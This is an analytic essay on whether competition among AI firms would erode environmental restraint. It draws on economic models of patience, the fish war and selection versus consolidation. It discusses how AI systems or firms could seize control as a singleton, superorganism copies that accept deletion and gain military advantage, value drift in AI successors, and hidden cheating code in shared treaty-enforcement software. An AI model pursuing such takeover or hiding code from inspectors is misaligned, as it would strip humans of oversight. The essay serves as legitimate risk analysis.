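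If strategy-stealing worked perfectly, competition would no longer affect which values survived. People could let AIs compete for them while they took their time deciding what they wanted from the future. The AIs would still have to keep people alive and protect them from the side effects of the competition.

Several features of software make decoupling more plausible for AIs than for humans. AIs don't grow old and hand over to children with different opinions. They can copy themselves exactly, and might be able to inspect each other's internal workings to check for disloyalty. An AI might also store its goals in a separate component, which it could leave unchanged while it improved everything else.

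The main counterargument is that preserving values across generations puts an agent at a disadvantage. Each new generation of AI may have a different design, and its makers have to check that it still wants what they want. An agent that accepts any successor can skip the checks and try riskier designs. A separate component labeled "goals" wouldn't remove the need for checks, because its effect could change when the rest of the system did. The most powerful human societies haven't been those that worked hardest to make their members think alike, and some countries gained lasting influence through colonies that later broke away.

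Testing its successors could slow a restrained firm's growth more than restraint itself does. Suppose c is 1 percent, and testing each new generation takes another 5 percent of growth. Restrained firms that started with half the economy would have 14 percent of it after their rivals had doubled 44 times, instead of 42 percent without the tests. These figures assume that the rivals don't test at all. But a paperclip maker has to make sure that its successors still aim to make paperclips, so testing would slow its growth about as much. Even a locust would have some reason to test its successors, because it would need them to pursue growth.

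Continued competition might therefore weaken paperclip makers as well as gardeners, and it wouldn't necessarily push every firm toward the same values. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still carry arbitrary features of their distant ancestors, because changing one part would disrupt too many others. A rule against overheating rivers might last in the same way if the first AI firms built it into their contracts, software and supply chains. A firm that dropped the rule would then struggle to find trading partners.

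## Whether competition favors patient agents and whether patience protects the environment

A firm that obeys a rule against overheating rivers spends money it could have reinvested. Competition works against every use of money except reinvestment, so it tends to favor owners who are willing to wait. Much environmental damage arrives decades after the profit that caused it, and a patient owner has more reason to prevent such damage, but only to things it expects to profit from later and that rivals can't take first.

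### Why saving wins

Suppose two owners start with equal capital and each earns 10 percent a year on it. One spends 1 percent of its capital each year and the other spends 3 percent, so their capital grows by 9 and 7 percent. After a century, the thriftier owner has 86 percent of the total. The result is the same whether the other owner spends the money on yachts or on chillers that limit environmental damage.

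Thrift can at first help owners who practice environmental restraint to compete. An owner who spends 2 percent of its capital on chillers and nothing on itself outgrows one who spends 3 percent on yachts, but still loses to one who buys neither.

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β, the value an agent puts today on a gain of 1 that arrives a year later. A β of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5 percent, and a perfectly patient agent has a β of 1.

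In 1928 Frank Ramsey guessed that differences in patience would eventually split society into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this. Households save while the return on capital exceeds their discount rate and run down their savings when it falls below. Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 2 percent and the next most patient has 3 percent. Both save while capital earns 5 percent, but each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so their saving lowers the return. At 2.5 percent only the first household is still saving. The return eventually settles at 2 percent, with the first household owning all the capital and everyone else living on wages. A gap of a hundredth of a percentage point would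 produce the same result more slowly.

Becker's proof covers an economy in a steady state, in which households live forever and can't borrow against future wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013) note in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that later models that divide time into separate periods can cycle or behave chaotically, and that in one example the impatient households never lose their capital for good. They show that these exceptions disappear in continuous time, where the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, whatever the starting point. They also cite a 1982 result for an economy with unrestricted borrowing, in which everyone except the most patient eventually consumes nothing.

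This extreme outcome depends on the falling return. Hayashi notes that if the return stayed constant, every household patient enough to save at that rate would grow richer without limit. Owners who differ in patience could therefore all prosper while AI firms had room to expand, and the less patient would start losing their capital as that room ran out.

### Which traders survive in markets

Becker's households know the future. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who have to bet on it. Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), gives each trader a survival index:

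ln β − Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each possible event and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and grows as the beliefs get worse. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption shrinks toward zero over time.

For example, suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One has a β of 0.99 but thinks heads comes up 60 percent of the time, and the other has a β of 0.98 and knows the odds. The first trader's index is −0.030 and the second's is −0.020, so the less patient trader wins. If the first trader had put the chance of heads at 55 percent, its index would have been −0.015 and it would have won. A patient firm can therefore beat a less patient but better-informed rival only if its own mistakes are small.

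Attitudes toward risk don't affect survival in this model, because traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. An earlier paper, Blume and Easley (1992), studied saving and investment rules directly. Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* (1997) summarized its result as selection for maximal patience, accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility. Logarithmic utility implies a moderate aversion to risk, under which losing half one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps.

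The 2006 result requires complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event, and Blume and Easley warn that it may fail if the economy grows too fast. Kogan, Ross and colleagues similarly find that the market reliably eliminates bad forecasters if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result does not extend much further. An economy of self-copying firms might well grow too fast for these results to hold. Someone who expects to be ten times richer next year has little reason to save, even if they are patient, so the most patient owner may not save the most.

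The survey also describes Dutta and Radner's result that firms that maximize the discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms following some other rules have a chance of surviving forever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms may therefore be ones that didn't maximize profits for their shareholders. An AI firm that pays no dividends would be well suited to survive, though its human owners would get nothing to live on.

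### The discount rate that evolution favors

Biologists and economists have also asked how much patience natural selection would produce in living things. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a mother who can give up food now so that her daughter has more at the same age. The daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying any rare gene that her mother has. A gene for making this sacrifice therefore spreads only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother gives up. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at a rate ρ, the interest rate i that makes the sacrifice just worthwhile is

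i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

With a generation of 28.9 years and no population growth, this is 2.4 percent a year, close to long-term interest rates.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title, accept the evolutionary approach but reject this prediction. A woman of 20 could save for her newborn daughter to use at 20, and a woman of 30 could save for hers to use at 30. By Rogers's reasoning, the first would need an interest rate of 3.5 percent a year and the second 2.3 percent, but a market has only one interest rate. Rogers also treats all children as equally valuable to their mother's lineage, although those who receive savings are more likely to survive. The match with real interest rates is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

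The point about relatedness still matters for AI firms because a perfect copy carries everything its parent would pass on, so the factor of two disappears and only ρ is left. Hanson similarly predicted in *Evolved Preferences* that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win as people found other ways to pass on information.

If AI firms lost the extra 2 percent and human owners kept it, Becker's result implies that the firms would eventually own all the capital. The humans would sell theirs voluntarily, a little at a time, because they wanted to spend the money sooner. Families that leased their land only to firms with chillers might sell it too.

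Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about growth. In their model, population rises to the maximum the environment can support, and selection favors people who give each future generation's welfare as much weight as their own. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the resulting discount rate equals the long-term growth rate of the population. He adds that people in rich Western countries save much less than the model predicts. In *Consumption and fitness*, Collins points out the hidden assumption that savers can keep their property and pass it on. Where rivals can seize savings, patience is much less of an advantage.

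### Why patient firms may still ignore the distant future

In a population that doubles every year, a copy made next year adds only half as much to a lineage's share as a copy made today. Selection therefore favors agents that discount future copies at the population's growth rate. Hanson found that selection at a space frontier produces settlers who are infinitely patient with investments whose returns keep up with the advancing frontier, but who discount returns that fall behind it.

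This is compatible with Becker's result. A perfectly patient owner still won't put money into something that earns 5 percent when other investments earn 10. Suppose a chiller would prevent $1 million of damage to the firm's own machines in 20 years. If the firm's capital grows by 10 percent a year, the chiller is worth buying only if it costs less than about $149,000. In an economy that had stopped growing, the same firm would pay up to $1 million.

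So the firms that competition favors would be most patient after growth had ended, when much of the damage to habitability might already have happened.

Patience can increase environmental damage. A project might cover farmland with solar collectors and earn 2 percent of its cost every year forever. An owner with a discount rate of 5 percent would reject it because the income is worth only 40 percent of the cost. A more patient owner, with a rate of 1 percent, would value the income at twice the cost and would build the project if no other investment paid better.

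### The fish war

A patient firm might preserve a resource it will need later. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, examined this idea in a model of two countries that fish the same sea. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, solved the game for any number of identical players.

At the start of each season the stock of fish is x, measured so that an unfished stock settles at 1. Each of n players catches c. The remaining fish, y, then grow to y^α by the next season, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5. A catch of c is worth ln c to a player, so increasing a catch by 1 percent adds about the same amount of value whatever its size.

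To decide how much to leave, a player needs to know what a larger stock is worth. If the stock is 1 percent larger, each player catches 1 percent more this season. The remaining fish also increase by 1 percent, which makes next season's stock α percent larger, and the player values that gain at αβ as much as the present one. Adding up all the seasons gives

1 + αβ + (αβ)² + … = 1/(1 − αβ)

Leaving 1 percent more fish affects only the later seasons, so it is worth αβ/(1 − αβ) times as much as catching 1 percent more now. Each player fishes until one more fish is worth the same in the net as in the water:

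1/c = [αβ/(1 − αβ)]/y

This gives y = c·αβ/(1 − αβ). Since the stock is divided into n catches and the fish that remain, x = nc + y, and the fraction left to regrow is

y/x = αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ)

When α is 0.5 and β is 1, y equals c, so the number of fish left in the sea equals one player's catch. A sole owner takes half the stock and leaves half. With two players, each takes a third and a third remains. With ten, each takes an eleventh and an eleventh remains.

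The following table is an illustration with α = 0.5. (A β of exactly 1 is a limiting case, because with no discounting at all the sum over future seasons would never end.)

| Players | Discount factor (β) | Fraction left to regrow | Long-run stock (unfished sea = 100) | Total catch per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 45% | 45 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 33 | 22 |
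| 2 | 0.9 | 29% | 29 | 21 |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 9 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8% | 8 | 7.0 |

The number of players matters much more than their patience. A sole owner would have to value next year's catch at only 18 percent of this year's to leave as few fish as ten perfectly patient players. Those ten players catch 0.83 each, but could each catch 2.5 if they all followed the rule of an equally patient sole owner. They catch less because a player who holds back shares the gain with all the others, as on Hardin's pasture.

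Antoniadou and colleagues prove that adding a player increases total fishing in any game of this kind with a single equilibrium in which everyone takes the same fixed fraction of the stock. The result holds even if the fish regrow unpredictably. Uncertainty doesn't change the fractions in the version above, but in other versions it can reduce or increase overfishing.

### What a patient owner would not protect

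Unlike the players in the fish war, a firm can sell its catch and invest the money elsewhere, which changes the result even for a sole owner with perfect patience. If the price of fish is steady, the firm leaves a fish in the water only if the fish's offspring will earn more than the money from selling it would. With α = 0.5, fish that regrow once a year, and a 10 percent annual return on other investments, the firm ends up leaving 45 percent of the stock each season. It leaves 25 percent if its capital doubles every year, and about 0.01 percent if its capital consists of machines that copy themselves every month.

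Unlike these owners, who all have a use for fish, an AI firm has no use for breathable air. Even an infinitely patient firm would therefore have no reason of its own to preserve it. The firm would limit heat, but only to a level that suited its machines.

### When patience would help

Sole ownership protects a resource when the owner needs it and can't earn much more by investing elsewhere. A firm can protect the lake that cools its machines by owning that lake, without controlling the whole economy. If all AI firms merged, the same reasoning would apply to the atmosphere, but again the merged firm would protect it only as far as its machines required.

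Patient rivals can also protect a shared resource by threatening to punish anyone who takes too much. In *The Great Fish War*, players respond only to the current fish stock, so they don't punish past overfishing. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let players respond to each other's past behavior and found that threats can leave everyone better off, although repeated or severe cheating limits how much they can cooperate.

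Suppose everyone follows the sole owner's rule until somebody cheats, and then the fish war resumes permanently. With α = 0.5, two players will keep to the rule if β is at least about 0.55, and ten will if it is at least about 0.62. Patience helps here because it makes players care about losing the future catch. But the threat works only if players believe it. A new fish war would also hurt the players who were cheated, so they might prefer to forgive the cheat and negotiate again, and the threat does little to deter a player who expects this.

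Fast growth weakens the threat of delayed fines. A firm whose capital doubles every month could cover a $1 million fine due in a year by investing $244 today. To deter such a firm, fines would have to arrive quickly or grow along with it. If the damage hurt only humans, the fines would also have to come from a government that still served humans or from firms that cared about humans.

A firm's patience benefits people if its goals include human lives. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a firm would value a life 200 years from now at about 1/17,000 of a life today. A perfectly patient firm would value them equally and might pay a great deal now to prevent a slow disaster. To keep up with its rivals, it would then have to offset that cost by saving more on everything else, which is impossible if a rival already reinvests all it earns.

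## Whether selection or consolidation comes first

Competition can remove environmental restraint only if it lasts long enough for selection to shrink restrained firms to a negligible share of the economy. Consolidation could end it sooner, either by leaving so few actors that they can agree on rules or by letting one of them command the rest. If restraint costs firms little, consolidation will probably come first. Whether humans kept a habitable planet would then depend on which actors remained.

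### How chance slows selection

The replicator equation leaves out luck. Suppose a restrained company and an unrestrained rival start at the same size. Restraint costs the first company s = 1 percent a year relative to the second, but lost customers, broken machines and lucky investments also change their relative size at random, typically by σ = 10 percent in a year. Random gains and losses partly cancel, so they add up only with the square root of time. After t years, selection has changed the companies' relative size by about s·t and chance has changed it by about σ√t. The two effects are equal when

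t = (σ/s)²

With these numbers, selection outweighs chance only after about 100 years. At s = 1 percent, the restrained company has a 38 percent chance of being larger after ten years, 16 percent after 100 and 2 percent after 400. If s is 0.1 percent, selection takes about 10,000 years to outweigh chance.

If firms grow by 10 percent a year, a restraint cost, c, of 10 percent gives an s of 1 percent, and a c of 1 percent gives an s of 0.1 percent. The Sun's output allows 44 doublings, which would take about 300 years at that growth rate. If c were 1 percent, luck would therefore still matter more than restraint when growth ended.

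Selection outweighs chance much sooner when costs are large. If c is 50 percent, it takes four years. Faster growth also shortens the time. If an AI economy ran ten times as fast, and chance fluctuations sped up equally, the 100 years would become ten. If the economy doubled every month, the time would fall to little more than a year.

Luck also averages out across firms. With 100 equal firms on each side and independent luck, chance has a tenth as much effect on the two groups' relative size as with one firm on each side, and selection outweighs it in a hundredth of the time. Restraint would still take centuries to disappear. Chance therefore matters most when only a few firms are left, so consolidation slows selection even before it ends competition.

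### Routes to consolidation

Training a model costs the same whether a firm then runs a thousand copies or a million, so large firms pay less per copy. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes one future in which each generation of models needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, and only the technology giants can compete. In another, training becomes cheap and models resemble generic drugs. Gahntz considers the outcome open.

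A lead can also compound. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with two leading companies that together use 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. For restraint alone to make a firm triple its supply while its rivals quadrupled theirs, c would have to be about 21 percent. Ordinary differences in business success could therefore concentrate the industry long before a c of 1 percent had any visible effect.

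Some countries could outgrow others in the same way. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95. I think 95 percent is too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15 percent to about 76. That might still be enough to dominate the world, unless several countries accelerated at nearly the same time.

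The size of the lead needed for conquest depends on the available weapons. Assadi suggests that a coalition with nuclear weapons and 5 percent of world output could have a lot of leverage over the other 95 percent. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the others without being much richer than they are.

Firms can also buy each other. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI bust like the railroad busts could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Restrained firms with thin profits might be among the first to need a buyer.

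### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes practices open only to minds that can be copied. A superorganism is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. It could save a worker's state when the worker is concentrating best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. No copy would work tired, and the same hardware might produce several times as much. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the others.

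When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market, and countries that ban them to fall behind countries that don't. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Individuals who fear death would refuse to launch a first strike that would destroy the enemy if retaliation would kill 90 percent of their own population, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

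AI firms might be superorganisms from the start, because a developer has no need to build workers that object to deletion. If all firms had this advantage, it wouldn't help any of them pull ahead, but it could help them keep agreements. Shulman proposes inspection teams of copies from every party to a treaty. The members would watch the same sensors, send only short public messages, and regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Such teams could gradually unite rival superorganisms under one authority. They should work well for limits on heat, which is harder to hide than a weapons program.

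In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that one powerful mind will soon rule the world. But Shulman also worries about the period before a single authority forms. Groups that fall behind may drop below subsistence, so they are under pressure to accept risky software changes that raise output but might alter their values. By the time they united, they might no longer care about protecting humans.

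### How concentrated AI is today

Chipmaking is closest to having a single winner. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC is becoming more open about the bargaining power this gives it. Ownership of AI chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

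None of the companies that develop the most advanced models is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each used at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Computing power used (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 |
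| SpaceXAI | 0.6 |

The estimates for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a four-month gap would matter much more in a faster-growing economy. A firm four months behind an otherwise identical rival would be 21 percent smaller if both doubled every year, and one-sixteenth the size if both doubled every month.

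*New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026) reports that prices are falling sharply, market leaders keep getting overtaken and startups earn most of the new revenue from AI applications. The study comes from a trade association of technology companies, which has an interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI's figures also show close competition. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) explains that market shares are hard to measure because revenue, the amount of text processed, downloads and web traffic are difficult to compare, and the available data don't cover the whole market.

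Concentration in chipmaking might be enough to protect habitability even if thousands of AI firms kept competing. Whoever controlled the chip supply could sell only to firms that practiced restraint. A chipmaker would have little commercial reason to do this, but a government could require it.

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are investigating possible monopolies in AI. Breaking up a dominant firm would reduce the risk that one company takes control. But it would also leave more firms competing, so selection against restraint would continue unless a common environmental rule stopped it.

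### Three conditions that could stop competition

Assadi assumes that competition decides the future if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong advantage for defenders. This gives a lower bound:

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each factor at 70 percent should see at least a 34 percent chance that competition decides the future. With three equal factors, the bound falls below 1 percent only if one is about 79 percent confident in each condition, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed. A strong defense does little for habitability, and without that factor the 34 percent bound rises to 49 percent. These figures are not probabilities of human extinction, because competition could decide the future and still leave Earth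 habitable.

Governments have protected the ozone layer by agreeing to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage it, without a world government to force them. Such agreements are harder when the parties can't verify each other's claims or commit to keeping their promises. Assadi discusses a proposal for countries to deposit large sums when they sign an environmental treaty, as security for their compliance. AI firms could make similar deposits, or jointly build software to enforce a treaty.

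But shared software might contain hidden code for cheating. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write code that would look harmless to expert readers but cheat in a nuclear inspection. The winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

Consolidation should make agreement easier. Among 100 firms there are 4,950 pairs that have to trust each other, but among five there are only ten. This is a reason to negotiate limits, like those AI companies proposed in 2026, while only a handful of companies can build the most advanced systems.

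Even if all three conditions fail, rapid technical change can stop any one practice from taking over. Farming displaced foraging over thousands of years, although early farmers were sicker and less well fed than foragers. Today, new technology may make an advantageous practice useless before it has spread everywhere. Assadi thinks this helps explain why disadvantageous practices can be so common. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

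This protects particular practices better than it protects restraint. New technology may change whether farmland or desert is the best site for a data center, but under almost any technology a firm saves money by ignoring damage that falls on others. An invention can remove the cost of some kinds of restraint, as cheap access to orbit might, but the next invention is unlikely to make it profitable for firms to protect people who aren't their customers.

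### The case for a singleton and its dangers

Bostrom argues for a singleton because, without one, selection would reappear at a higher level. If one country makes its firms cool their waste water and another doesn't, the first country grows more slowly and loses influence, much as a restrained firm does. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can tax or ban harmful practices without losing influence to them, but it would have to prevent challenges from within.

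In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) explains that a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if its followers favored each other enough that everyone else gained by joining. To protect habitability, a singleton might only need to enforce limits on heat and pollution, as long as it could overrule the most powerful firm.

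If war broke out first, restrained agents might survive even if they were not the strongest side. Bostrom suggests that rival coalitions would compete for allies, and that advanced minds might be able to make permanent commitments. A weaker group could then join the eventual winners in return for guaranteed safety. Humans would have to make such a deal while they still had something to offer. Bostrom would rather create a singleton directly, because a war would waste resources and might kill everyone.

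The greatest danger is that nobody could correct a bad singleton. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, other countries overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to better-run neighbors. A world regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It could also last forever if surveillance became good enough to detect every challenge. An attempt to create a singleton by force could start a major war.

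Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human organization has grown from small bands to states and international institutions. Assadi describes the same trend but observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life, and selection could resume once it broke up.

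### What consolidation would preserve

Once a firm has no rivals, it no longer loses market share by showing restraint, but it still needs a reason to spare Earth. Consolidation therefore preserves whatever restraint the surviving firms still have, and they may have none.

Suppose c is 10 percent and restrained firms start with half the economy. They hold 29 percent of it after 13 doublings and 4.5 percent after 44. If the firms agreed on common rules at either point, the restrained ones would have roughly that share of the bargaining power. If one firm took over instead, with a chance of winning proportional to its size, these percentages would be the chances that the winner practiced restraint. The real chances would be lower if firms got ahead by neglecting protection, and higher if governments backed restrained firms. Early consolidation is better for restraint, but it leaves less time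 to find out whether the winner can be trusted with so much power.

Competition can also continue between divisions of one company. If the company gives the most chips to the divisions with the highest returns, a division that pays to keep its river cool will get fewer chips and shrink relative to the others.

Shulman's method of improving workers could remove restraint even faster than market competition. Suppose a superorganism tests 1,000 copies, half of them restrained. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and restrained copies score 1 percent lower on average. The best performer, which becomes the next template, has about a 42 percent chance of being restrained. In a market with a c of 1 percent, restrained firms would need 44 doublings to fall from half the economy to 42 percent. But one organization can change its own test much more easily than competing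 firms can agree on a rule. If it rejects every copy that would overheat a river before comparing scores, the next template will be restrained.
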